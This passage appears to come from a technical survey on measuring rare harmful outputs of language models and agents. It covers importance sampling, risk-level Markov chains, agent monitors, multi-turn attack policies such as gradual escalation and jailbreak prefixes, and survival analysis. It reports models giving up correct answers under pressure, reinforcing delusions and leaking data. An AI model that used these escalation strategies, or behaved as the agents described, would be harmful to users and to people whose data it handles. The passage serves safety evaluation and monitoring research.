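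For the proposal, Angell and colleagues used a version of the target model with its internal activations shifted so that it refused less often. A stronger shift makes harmful responses more common but also increases the mismatch with the target. To limit the mismatch, they could blend the proposal's token probabilities with the target's, or let the target finish a response that the proposal had started. Once the target takes over, each token's probability ratio is 1, so additional tokens don't make the weights less stable. They chose the settings with the cross-entropy method, using 10% of the queries.

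Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Overall, weighted sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for estimating how often answers to innocent questions contained flattery or made-up facts, and its advantage was largest where these were rarest.

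The comparison is weak evidence about rarer harm because plain sampling gives imprecise estimates. If 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful, the 95% interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. At a true probability of 1 in 10,000, a plain sample of that size contains one harmful response on average, and the comparison left out queries whose plain sample contained none. Estimates far below that level are therefore unconfirmed.

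Weighting can also magnify a judge's mistakes. If the target refuses 99.9% of the time and the proposal only 10%, a refusal from the proposal has an average weight of about 10. If the judge mistakes one such refusal for harm among 1,000 samples, the estimate rises by about one percentage point.

### The effect of rewording

Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the queries 25 times each, without trying to get past the refusals. The estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, these were the estimates for the original and for the most harmful of its rewordings:

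| Model | Original | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 45% |

Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the difference, and the very low estimates for the original queries may be underestimates, but plain sampling shows that much of the effect is real. For 100 of the queries, the researchers drew 100 responses to the original and 100 to its worst rewording. The share of queries with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen.

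Some rewordings also made the request milder. One changed a question about beating up a neighbour without getting caught into one about "physically" confronting the neighbour and avoiding detection. A model might reasonably be more likely to answer the second version. But users phrase their questions in many ways, so even a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk from a topic.

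### Forecasts for queries nobody has tested

Developers also need to know how bad the worst of many future queries will be. If a share F(t) of queries have a harm probability of at most *t*, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds *t* is

1 − F(t)^n.

If one query in 1,000 has a harm probability above 10%, a sample of 2,000 queries has an 86% chance of including at least one such query. Angell and colleagues estimated *F* from 30% of their reworded queries and predicted the other 70% well. However, if they split the set by individual rewording, most of that 70% were variants of queries they had already tested. This approach also forecasts zero for any risk level above the highest in the test set.

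Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from a test set to larger numbers of queries. They gave each query with harm probability *p* the score −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest score grows linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores. Along the line, each tenfold increase in queries divides the logarithm of the highest harm probability by a constant. If the highest harm probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000.

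Tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful text per substance. That probability excludes every other wording, so it can be far below the hitting probability. In a smaller test, they sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%. They suggested importance sampling as a way to obtain such probabilities with less computation, and Angell and colleagues have since shown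 that it can work. The extrapolation also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, an assumption that attackers who adapt to the model would violate.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had earlier compared the two approaches on small models with random prompts. Importance sampling over the prompts tended to be more accurate than extrapolating from the model's output scores.

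### What a bound adds to an estimate

An importance-sampling estimate is unbiased and never negative, so it exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 therefore implies, with 95% confidence, that the true probability is at least 1 in 200,000. This lower limit is weak, and it doesn't hold for an estimate picked as the highest of 25. The estimate itself has neither the certainty of the prefix-tree bounds nor the known error rate of a Clopper–Pearson interval.

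No similar argument gives an upper limit, because the proposal may have missed most of the harm. For one query, the estimate for Qwen was zero, but for a rewording it was 14%. One remedy is to flip a coin before each response to decide whether the target or the proposal generates all of it. If the weights use the average of the two models' probabilities as q(x), no weight can exceed 2, which makes a valid confidence interval possible. But harm that the proposal never generates can appear only in the target's half of the samples, so ruling out very rare harm would take at least as many responses as plain sampling.

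## An absorbing chain fitted to the actions of AI agents

Prefix trees and weighted sampling both work with the probabilities of single tokens. For an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a file reader or an email program, it is simpler to model the steps of a run. A run may contain only a dozen tool calls, and much of the harm an agent can do comes from those calls. Dhodapkar and Pishori (*SAFETYDRIFT*, 2026) gave each step of such runs a risk label, fitted a Markov chain to the labels and applied the textbook absorption formulas almost unchanged.

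The paper's opening example is an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. It searches the database, reads customer emails, saves them to a working file and sends a message that includes the raw data. Each step looks reasonable by itself, but together they leak private information.

### From tool calls to five risk levels

The state of a run has three parts:

- data exposure, the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, on a five-point scale from none to credentials such as passwords
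- tool power, the most powerful type of tool it has used so far (reading, writing files, running code or using the network)
- reversibility, which is whether the latest action can be undone fully, partly or not at all

This gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 states. Twelve rules sort them into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, a run is mild if it has read sensitive data, critical if it has also used the network, and violated if its latest action is also irreversible.

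Reversibility can fall during a run, though data exposure and tool power cannot, so by the rules alone a run would drop from violated to critical as soon as the agent did something reversible. Dhodapkar and Pishori prevent this by making the violated level absorbing. They argue that nobody can unsend an email, which is a reasonable justification when the leak is real.

The labels depend on which tool the agent used, not on what it sent. An agent that emails a properly anonymised summary gets the same label as one that emails the whole file. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks. An agent can also meet the conditions for a violation without sending anything after it reads the sensitive data, for example by searching the web, opening a sensitive file and then permanently deleting a local file.

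Claude Sonnet performed 40 tasks in a simulated environment, most of them several times, which produced 357 runs:

| Task category | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 (3%) | Below 5% from any level |
| System administration | 90 | 4 (4%) | Below 5% from any level |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 (80%) | 56% to 67%, depending on the level |
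| Research and communication | 100 | 100 (100%) | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |

The last column comes from a separate chain for each category. Dhodapkar and Pishori also fitted one chain to all categories together, using the 2,375 transitions in 285 training runs:

| Present level | Next: safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
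| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | Below 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

### Does every agent eventually violate?

In this pooled chain, the probability of eventually reaching a violation is 1 from every level. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that, because data exposure and tool power never fall, every agent will eventually violate safety if nobody supervises it. But this only means that the risk can't fall, not that it must rise, so an agent that never opens a sensitive file can stay at the safe level forever.

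A violation is certain in this chain because every level has some path to one and there is no state for a finished task. In reality, 171 of the 357 runs (48%) ended without a violation. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which presents a method for fitting chains to agent runs, makes both success and failure absorbing. If Dhodapkar and Pishori had added an absorbing "finished" state, the fitted probability of a violation would have matched the observed share, which is 52% overall and 4% in system administration.

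The recorded runs were also finite, averaging 8 steps and never exceeding 25, whereas the pooled table implies that a run takes about 14 steps on average to get from safe to violated. Dhodapkar and Pishori accept that agents normally finish and stop, and they recommend using the probability of a violation within the expected length of the task.

A violation is certain in an endless run, as in an endless text, only if the hazards add up to infinity. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for agents. A fixed set of transitions can't show whether the condition holds beyond the longest run observed.

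*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested agents against an adaptive attacker in 180 scenarios, first with at most four turns per run and then with at most ten. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%, far less than the rise to 76% expected if the hazard per turn were constant. The difference may be because some scenarios were much harder to exploit than others or because some runs ended early.

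### Why "mild" looked worse than "critical"

In the pooled chain, an agent at the mild level has a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% at the critical level. The mild level appears riskier because the chain combines different kinds of task. Mild steps occurred disproportionately in communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation, while critical steps were spread over all four categories. Dhodapkar and Pishori report that within each category the higher levels are more dangerous.

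An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in communication tasks, the chance of a violation at the next step is 20% from mild and 30% from critical, while in technical tasks it is 0.5% from mild and 1% from critical. Critical is worse in both types of task. But if communication tasks account for 80% of the mild steps and only 20% of the critical ones, the pooled chances are 16.1% from mild and 6.8% from critical. A monitor using the pooled figures would intervene at the wrong level.

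Pooling also distorts how risk appears to change over time. If two equally large groups of runs have constant hazards of 20% and 1% per step, the pooled hazard at the first step is 10.5%. The riskier runs fail sooner, so by the tenth step they make up only 13% of the surviving runs and the pooled hazard has fallen to 3.4%, even though the hazard within each group has not changed.

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes this effect in human populations. The rate at which released prisoners reoffend falls over time. Gradual reform of individuals can explain this decline, but it would also occur if there were two groups, "the reformed and the incorrigible", and each person's risk stayed constant.

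If we fit a single chain to the first ten steps of the two groups, dividing all failures by all steps taken, its constant hazard is 7.0%. It then predicts:

| Failure within | The two groups | The single fitted chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10.5% | 7.0% |
| 10 steps | 49.4% | 51.8% |
| 50 steps | 69.7% | 97.4% |
| 100 steps | 81.7% | 99.9% |

The single chain is nearly right at ten steps, the length it was fitted to, so checking it at that length would reveal little error. It underestimates the risk at the start and greatly overestimates it later.

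A mixture of Markov chains is generally not a Markov chain, as *On the conditional joint probability distributions of phase-type* (2018) notes. In the example, a run that has survived ten steps probably belongs to the safer group, so its past contains information that its present label doesn't. The 2018 paper generalises a model from 1955 in which some workers move between types of job and others always stay in the same one. *Variational Markov chain mixtures with automatic component selection* (2024) points out that standard methods tacitly assume a single chain generated all the data. That assumption is justified for repeated simulations of one fixed model, but much less so for data from different people or tasks.

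Separate chains for each category solve the problem only if the tasks within a category are alike. The 80% violation rate in data handling could mean that each task has an 80% chance of a violation, or that eight of the ten tasks always end in one and two never do. Repeated runs can distinguish these cases, because two runs of the same task would both end in a violation 64% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes a similar comparison for successful runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori have the necessary repeated runs but don't report violation rates for individual tasks.

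### Testing whether the past matters

An ordinary Markov chain is first-order, meaning that it predicts the next state from the present one alone. A second-order chain also uses the state before the present one, and a third-order chain uses the two states before it. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's tests, the first-order chain predicted the next risk level correctly 75.3% of the time, the second-order chain 81.6% and the third-order chain 83.6%. A chi-squared test rejected the first-order model (p < 0.001), but Dhodapkar and Pishori kept it because it is simpler and the improvement seemed modest.

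The first-order result is weaker than it sounds, because in every row of the pooled table the most likely next level is the current one. A chain that predicts the most likely level therefore always predicts no change, and is right whenever the level stays the same. To do better, the second-order chain must correctly predict some of the changes, which a warning system needs to anticipate.

Dhodapkar and Pishori defend their first-order monitor mainly on the grounds that a second-order one detected no more violations. In 72 test runs, both monitors caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 harmless runs (11.8%). The first-order monitor warned an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. A language model that evaluated each action separately caught 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of harmless runs.

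But the task category alone could produce the same detection and false-alarm rates. The test set had the same mix of categories and violations as the full set, so it should have contained about 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them with violations. Flagging all 40 would catch 36 violations and raise four false alarms. The monitor looks up its probabilities by category, and with a threshold of 50% it would flag every data-handling run and no technical run. The second-order monitor could do little better than this. The language-model judge did not have the violation rates for each category, so the comparison is weak evidence of the Markov chain's value. A better test would use new tasks within one category, only some of which end in violations.

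A fitted chain can also match the final outcomes when the Markov property fails. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* simulated 15 sets of runs from a second-order chain and fitted first-order chains to them. A test that compared the times to success rejected none of the fitted chains. The Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit but penalises extra parameters, rejected all 15. The paper recommends using both tests and, if either rejects the chain, dividing the runs into more uniform groups or choosing better labels. The paper has validated this procedure only on synthetic runs.

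For agents, one important piece of history is how long ago the user stated a rule. Shen and colleagues tested this with 103 tasks, such as cleaning up an inbox without deleting emails unless the user approves. With GPT-5.5, 12.4% of runs completed the task but broke the rule when a long, harmless conversation came between the rule and the task. The rate was 1.0% when the conversation was short or the task description repeated the rule. Shen and colleagues then added software that reminded the agent of relevant rules and checked its actions before carrying them out, and observed no such failures due to forgotten rules. The states in *SAFETYDRIFT* record neither the age of a rule nor whether the user stated one, so two runs in the same state can have very different hazards.

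Recent actions still help predict the next one. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) found that knowing the previous action reduced uncertainty about the next, measured as entropy, by 51% to 68% across twelve public datasets. On a set of simulated customer-service tasks, a single diagram of possible transitions fitted the runs of four different models. Cho and colleagues conclude that within these tasks, the tools and instructions shape the order of actions more than the model does. However, their measure of fit only tests whether the diagram allows each transition, so two models could fit the same diagram and still take the harmful branch at very different rates. Dhodapkar and Pishori found similar rates for two Claude models. Steps from the mild state led directly to a violation 11.6% of the time for Haiku and 11.9% for Sonnet, but they had only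 19 runs of Haiku.

### A monitor that learns a chain for each task

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar monitor, originally called Pro2Guard. Experts choose yes-or-no conditions for each kind of task, rather than one set of risk levels for all tasks. The conditions might be whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is a state. The software counts transitions in recorded runs, and a model checker computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from its present state. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

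In one of their examples, the chain has an 86% probability of never reaching the unsafe state. This is possible because, unlike the pooled chain in *SAFETYDRIFT*, it has safe states with no path to the unsafe state.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested what happens when the monitor intervenes, whereas Dhodapkar and Pishori only checked warnings against recorded runs. These are the results for a household agent based on GPT-4o mini:

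| Response to a warning | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, stopping the agent nearly eliminated unsafe runs, but at least 87% of runs were then neither unsafe nor complete. A warning kept the agent far more useful than stopping it did, but more runs were unsafe.

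The same trade-off appeared in tests on a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. When the monitor required a 30% probability of staying safe, it raised no false alarms on safe drives. At 50% the false-alarm rate was 75%, and at 70% it was 100%. The 70% setting also gave the longest advance warning, 38.7 seconds before a collision.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs. They calculate that guaranteeing an error of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. With so few runs, the estimation method can matter as much as the data. For these tasks they add one to the count of every physically possible transition, so that a transition missing from the sample doesn't get a probability of zero. If a state has four possible next states, one of them harmful, and the agent has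 left it five times without moving to the harmful one, the estimated chance of that move is still 1/9, or 11%.

More runs would reduce this error but not correct a poor choice of states. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues note that their guarantees don't cover a chain whose states leave out relevant history. For example, if the conditions omit how long the stove has been on, the chain gives the same risk after one minute as after an hour, however many runs it is fitted to.

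## Conversations over many turns

So far, the model or agent has worked alone after receiving a prompt or task, but in a conversation a user adds a message after every reply. The prefix can still serve as the state, because it contains both sides of the conversation. However, the model supplies probabilities only for its own tokens, so the chain's transition probabilities are undefined wherever the user writes, and the chance that the conversation ever turns harmful has no definite value.

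One way to fill the gaps is to assume a user policy, which gives the probability of each user message given the conversation so far. The model and the policy together form an ordinary Markov chain, with a hitting probability and a hazard at each turn. Both depend on the user policy as well as the model, so the same model can have a low risk with one user and a high risk with another.

The other way is to look for the worst case. If the user may choose any message from an allowed set, the conversation is a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain in which someone picks the next move at some of the states. While the model writes, the risk is still the average over its possible next tokens. At the user's turn, a maximum replaces the average:

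h\*(s) = max h\*(s + u),

where the maximum runs over all allowed messages *u*, and s + u is the conversation *s* followed by *u*. An attacker gains nothing by choosing at random, since an average over messages never exceeds the best of them.

As an invented example, suppose that a direct request for something harmful succeeds 1% of the time. A preparatory question never produces harm, but a direct request that comes right after one succeeds 10% of the time. The user can send four messages:

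| User policy | Chance of harm within four messages |
|---|---|
| Always ask directly | 3.9% |
| Flip a coin before each message | 8.6% |
| Prepare, ask, prepare, ask | 19% |

The last policy is the best possible, as we can check by working backwards from the fourth message. The model is the same in all three rows, and a test that sent only single requests would measure a risk of 1%.

*TRACE*, a paper on multi-turn safety, shows that for a fixed policy, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in *T* turns is at most the sum of the average risks at each turn, however strongly the turns depend on each other. With an average risk of 0.1% at each of 50 turns, the chance is at most 5%. The averages are taken over one user's conversations, so the sum must be recalculated for any other user.

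### Guarantees against the worst user

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to bound the worst case. They define a model's robustness as the lowest probability, over all allowed users, that *k* turns in a row stay safe. These users can see the conversation so far before choosing each message. If every safe conversation stays safe for one more turn with probability at least *p*, whatever the user does, the robustness is at least p^k. With *p* at 95%, the guarantee is about 60% for ten turns and 8% for 50.

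The paper's method gave lower bounds on the probability that a model stays safe through five turns, ranging from 28% for Vicuna-7B to 55% for GPT-4o. When attacked with Crescendo, which moves gradually from harmless questions to harmful ones, the models stayed safe through five turns in 46% to 78% of trials, and each model's rate was above its own bound.

However, the guarantee doesn't cover Crescendo, because it applies only to users whose messages differ from a reference message by a few characters (five in the main tests). Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Also, *p* is a minimum over all safe conversations, and a sample can easily miss the worst ones.

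One of their theoretical improvements also fails. A model has "safety persistence" if, against any allowed user, a safe conversation stays safe and keeps a set share of its distance from the unsafe region with probability at least β. They argue that the bound β^k beats p^k whenever β is larger than *p*, the lowest probability that a safe conversation stays safe. But β can't be larger than *p*, because every conversation that stays safe and keeps its distance has stayed safe, so the probability of staying safe is always at least β.

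### C3LLM: a random user on a graph of questions

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, instead assume a user policy and estimate the risk under it. Their method, C3LLM, works as follows:

1. Start from a harmful target, such as instructions for making a particular poison. The main tests used 68 targets, 28 on chemical and biological weapons and 40 on cybercrime.
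2. Have language models write milder questions about people or books connected with the target, and keep 100 of them. For a target about explosives, one question might concern Alfred Nobel's main contribution to history.
3. Link two questions in a graph if their meanings are similar but not nearly identical, according to a numerical similarity score.
4. Draw a sequence of five questions from a Markov process on this graph and put them to the model in a single conversation.
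5. Have GPT-4o judge whether any of the five replies reveals the target information.
6. Repeat this for 50 conversations and compute a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the chance of a catastrophic reply.

The simulated user never repeats a question, so the current question alone can't be the state. Wang and colleagues add the set of questions already used, which restores the Markov property.

They tested four user policies. The first picks questions at random and puts a jailbreak text before each with probability 20%. The second follows links in the graph, and the third does the same but ends on a question close to the target. The fourth adapts to the model: after an answer it tends to move towards the target, and after a refusal it tends to move away. These are the results for cybercrime, with the median lower and upper limits over the 40 targets:

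| Model | Random, with jailbreaks | Linked questions | Linked, ending near the target | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0.1–11% | 0.1–11% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 26–55% | 43–72% | 39–68% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 40–69% | 53–81% | 57–83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |

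On chemical and biological targets, the lower and upper limits for Claude Sonnet 4 were 0.1% and 11% under every policy, which corresponds to one catastrophic conversation in 50. With no catastrophic conversations in 50, the upper limit would still be 7%, so samples of this size can't show that a model is very safe.

How often a user succeeds depends heavily on their policy. Jailbreak texts were the most effective approach against DeepSeek-R1 and the least effective against Claude Sonnet 4, which was much more vulnerable to a series of related questions. An upper limit for one policy therefore does not apply to a user who follows another. The lower limit is more general, because if a random user succeeds at least 20% of the time, the best attacker who can send the same messages must do at least as well.

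The guarantee covers only conversations of five questions from a fixed set of 100, as judged by GPT-4o, which can make mistakes. The 95% confidence applies to each interval separately. With 68 targets and four policies, each model has 272 intervals, and up to 14 of them could be expected to miss the true value.

The Markov process in C3LLM describes only how the user picks questions. Whether the model refuses can depend on everything said earlier, so for the adaptive user even the extended state leaves out relevant history. This doesn't affect the intervals, which require only that the 50 conversations be independent draws from the same policy. The method avoids the problem that undermined the fitted chains for agents, but it can't predict the risk of a sixth question.

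Wang and colleagues conclude that tests with single questions substantially underestimate the risk. In 95 of 160 cybercrime cases with Claude Sonnet 4, the certified lower limit was more than five percentage points above the share of single questions that produced harm. Part of this gap arises because a conversation gives the user five chances. Compared with fixed five-question conversations, the lower limit was that much higher in only 16 cases.

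The surrounding conversation can also affect how harmful a reply is. In some examples, a model refused a harmful question when it was asked alone but answered it when it was asked among unrelated harmless ones. In others, earlier turns clarified an ambiguous question, and the reply became more specific and more dangerous.

### Measuring the hazard turn by turn

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can show when in a conversation the risk is highest, which a single probability for the whole conversation can't. It estimates the hazard at each turn, meaning the probability of a failure at that turn if there has been none before. It can also use conversations that end without a failure. These are called "censored", because we know only that no failure happened up to the last turn.

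*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applies survival analysis to 36,951 turns from nine models. Each conversation began with a factual question that the model answered correctly. Up to eight challenges followed, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. The event was the model's first wrong answer, so the study measures how easily users can talk a model out of a correct answer and is only indirect evidence about harmful text.

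In one study, sudden shifts between one user message and the next greatly increased the hazard, with an estimated hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. A larger total shift since the start of the conversation appeared protective, and the researchers suggest that models adapt to a conversation that changes gradually.

Both findings need a narrower reading because the challenges came from eight fixed templates about the same question. A "shift" is therefore the distance in meaning between, say, "Are you sure?" and a message that proposes a specific wrong answer. A large shift may raise the hazard because proposing an answer is more persuasive. The study has no conversations in which the user changes the subject.

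The protective effect may be an artefact, because the total shift is a running sum that grows with every turn the conversation survives. If each message differs from the last by 0.5, a conversation that fails at the second challenge has a total of 0.5, and one that survives all eight has 3.5. A statistical model that summarises each conversation by its total will then associate large totals with long survival, even if the shifts have no effect. Li and colleagues cite such a model as evidence that the effect is real. They also report that the quarter of conversations with the largest totals failed sooner, after a median of 4.2 turns compared with nearly eight for the low-risk group, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

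They then built a warning system from their estimates and ran it on recorded conversations. It raised an alert before the first wrong answer in 76% of 88 failing conversations and gave a false alarm in 19% of 52 others. A simple threshold on the shifts gave early alerts in 62% of the failing conversations and false alarms in 32% of the others.

### Flat, early and two-peaked hazards

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, looked at the shape of the hazard over 20 steps. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each step, a model chose between taking a small reward, which ended the run, and waiting for a larger one. Taking the small reward counted as failure, though it isn't harmful. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, they found three patterns:

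- GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start, after which the hazard dropped.
- Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had two peaks, one early and one late.

Across all models, 6.2% of runs failed at the first step. If that hazard had stayed constant, 72% would have failed by the twentieth step, but only 17.6% did. Pooling could account for some of the decline in hazard, because the groups differed widely in risk. An instruction to act as a child multiplied the odds of failure at each step by 8.7 compared with one to act as an adult.

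Pooling groups with constant hazards can never make the average hazard rise, so the late peaks mean that the hazard changed within at least some of the runs, possibly because the models had access to the step number. A chain with only the states "waiting" and "failed" can't reproduce such a peak, because its hazard is the same at every step. It would need the step number in its state, or several waiting states with different risks.

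### Survival curves for safety

In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how long conversations survived by the safety of the replies. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images and text, to withstand users who approach a harmful goal in small steps. During part of the training, an attacker model wrote each new message in response to the last reply. The test conversations had one to ten turns. A judge scored the safety of each reply from −3 to 3, and a conversation failed at the first reply that scored below 2.

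This threshold is stricter than it looks. The judge's instructions assign a score of 0 to a bare refusal and 1 to a plain "no" without any explanation or alternative, so a model could fail just by refusing too curtly. The paper also gives the share of conversations estimated to survive ten turns under other thresholds:

| A reply fails if it scores below | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
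| 0 | 9% | 80% |
| 1 | 5% | 74% |
| 2 | 4% | 71% |
| 3 | 2% | 42% |

The first row is the closest to actual harm, and the improvement there is just as clear. A constant hazard of about 21% per turn would leave 9% of conversations unabsorbed after ten turns, and a hazard of about 2% would leave 80%.

These figures are Kaplan–Meier estimates. Each is the product of the survival rates at every turn up to that point, calculated from the conversations still running. The test conversations lasted 6.3 turns on average, so the later part of the curve is based on the longer ones. That part describes the whole set only if the shorter conversations would have been equally risky had they continued.

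### Do conversations return to safety?

A survival curve stops at the first failure and therefore treats failure as permanent. Hu and colleagues also report how many conversations contained an unsafe reply at any point and how many failed at the last turn:

| Model | Unsafe at some point | Failed at the last turn |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 82.1% | 55.7% |
| 3B, after training | 32.2% | 2.6% |
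| 7B, before training | 67.9% | 44.3% |
| 7B, after training | 28.2% | 3.4% |

If both columns use the same threshold, about a third of the conversations with an unsafe reply ended with a safe one before training, and around 90% did after training. An unsafe reply is therefore far from absorbing, at least when each reply is labelled separately. The reader still has the earlier unsafe text, however. The return to a safe reply also can't be attributed to the model alone, because the last message may have been easier to refuse than the one that caused the failure.

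Simhi and colleagues, whose two-state chains for refusals appeared in the section on the Waluigi effect, argue that a conversation's history can trap a model. They measure this by the trace of the transition table, the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state. The trace would be 1 if the next label didn't depend on the present one. Averaged over the open models, it was generally higher, so a label tended to be more likely after itself than after the other label.

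The trace also indicates how long a trap lasts. In a two-state chain, the influence of the starting state is multiplied at each step by the trace minus 1. With the refusal rates given earlier (about 90% after a refusal and 30% otherwise), the trace is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6, so the factor is 0.6. The gap in refusal rates between the two starting states is therefore 60 percentage points at the next answer but about 8 points at the fifth. The influence would last longer if earlier answers also matter, but a trace above 1 is not enough to tell whether they do.

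The model's general character can also change over a long conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks this change with a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to its usual role as a helpful assistant. Its case studies show three ways a model can leave this role: a single jailbreak, a user who escalates slowly, and a conversation whose content draws the model out of the role without anyone intending it. In the third case, models reinforced a user's delusions or encouraged suicidal thoughts, even though the user never asked for anything harmful.

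To bring the models back, the researchers used activation capping, which limits how far the activations can move along this direction. When they replayed the conversations with the cap in place, the models kept their usual character and behaved less harmfully. Like the reminders and special markers in earlier sections, the cap is an outside intervention, so its success doesn't show how often a model would return without help. The replays also reused the original user messages. A person who received a calmer reply at the third turn would probably have written something different at the fourth, so the real effect could be larger or smaller than the replays suggest.

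### Two models in conversation

If a second model takes the user's place, the conversation receives no outside input and both sides choose tokens by known rules. The two models, their instructions and their sampling settings therefore define a single Markov chain over transcripts. Hitting probabilities are again defined without any assumption about human behaviour, and we can ask where the conversations end up if nobody interrupts them.

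Ko and Geiping traced how their 20-turn debates, also discussed in the section on the Waluigi effect, developed across 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted the average for the topic, which left mostly style and approach. When two copies of the same model debated, the conversations started close together but gradually moved towards a region typical of that model. The result was similar when the copies had no assigned side and in a smaller set of repeats with different random seeds.

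Their numerical test of separation is weaker than it seems. For each model, they divided the average squared distance from its endpoints to those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own endpoints. They interpret ratios above 1 as separation, and all eight models had ratios between 1.5 and 4.1. But the average squared distance between two groups equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres, so the ratio can never be below 1. If two models had exactly the same endpoints, the ratio would be 2, and four of the eight models had ratios below that.

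The content of the debates is better evidence that the regions differ. Claude Haiku commented most on the conversation itself, scoring 0.33 out of 1, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5, the next highest. Grok 4.1 was the most adversarial and agreed least.

When two different models debated, each usually ended up between its own region and its partner's. On a scale from 0 (the model stays at its usual endpoint) to 1 (it reaches its partner's), Claude Haiku moved by 0.27 on average and GPT-4.1 nano by 0.67. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation. A model's endpoint therefore depends on its partner, much as its risk depends on its user. But these debates all began from a neutral statement, so they don't show whether a model can leave its region once it has settled there.

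The best-known end state of this kind comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model. According to Ko and Geiping, it describes a "spiritual bliss" state that copies of Claude reached in more than 90% of their conversations with each other. The copies began by discussing philosophy, then thanked each other, and finally exchanged symbols with very few words.

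The writer Scott Alexander suggests that this happens because each copy returns its partner's attitude in a slightly stronger form. If every reply were 10% warmer than the last, the warmth would be nearly seven times as great after 20 replies. This can't be a general rule for models that talk to themselves, because in the debates without assigned sides, the models' opinions settled at levels that differed from model to model instead of growing steadily more extreme.

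Even a rate above 90% doesn't prove that the state is absorbing. Compare two invented chains. In the first, a conversation enters the end state with probability 11.3% at each turn and never leaves. In the second, it enters with probability 30% and leaves again with probability 3%. The shares of conversations in the end state are:

| Chain | After 20 turns | After 40 turns | After 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
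| Never leaves | 91% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Leaves with probability 3% per turn | 91% | 91% | 91% |

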